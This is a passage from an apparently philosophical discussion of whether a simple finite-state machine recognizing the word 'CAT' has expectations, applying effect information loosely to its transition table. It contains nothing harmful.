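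An expectation of a T or an R would be hard to find among these causes and effects, even in an integrated CAT machine. The keys and the lamp would lie outside the integrated part, as the animat's sensors and motors do. We can still apply the idea of effect information loosely to the table. If all six states and all six letters are equally likely, the next state is q3 one time in twelve and d five times in six. If the machine is in q2, the chance of q3 rises to one in three, and the chance of d falls to two in three. So q2 makes acceptance four times as likely, although d is still twice as likely as q3. Being in q2 changes these chances, but that doesn't make q3 the outcome that would fulfil an expectation or d the one that would disrupt it.
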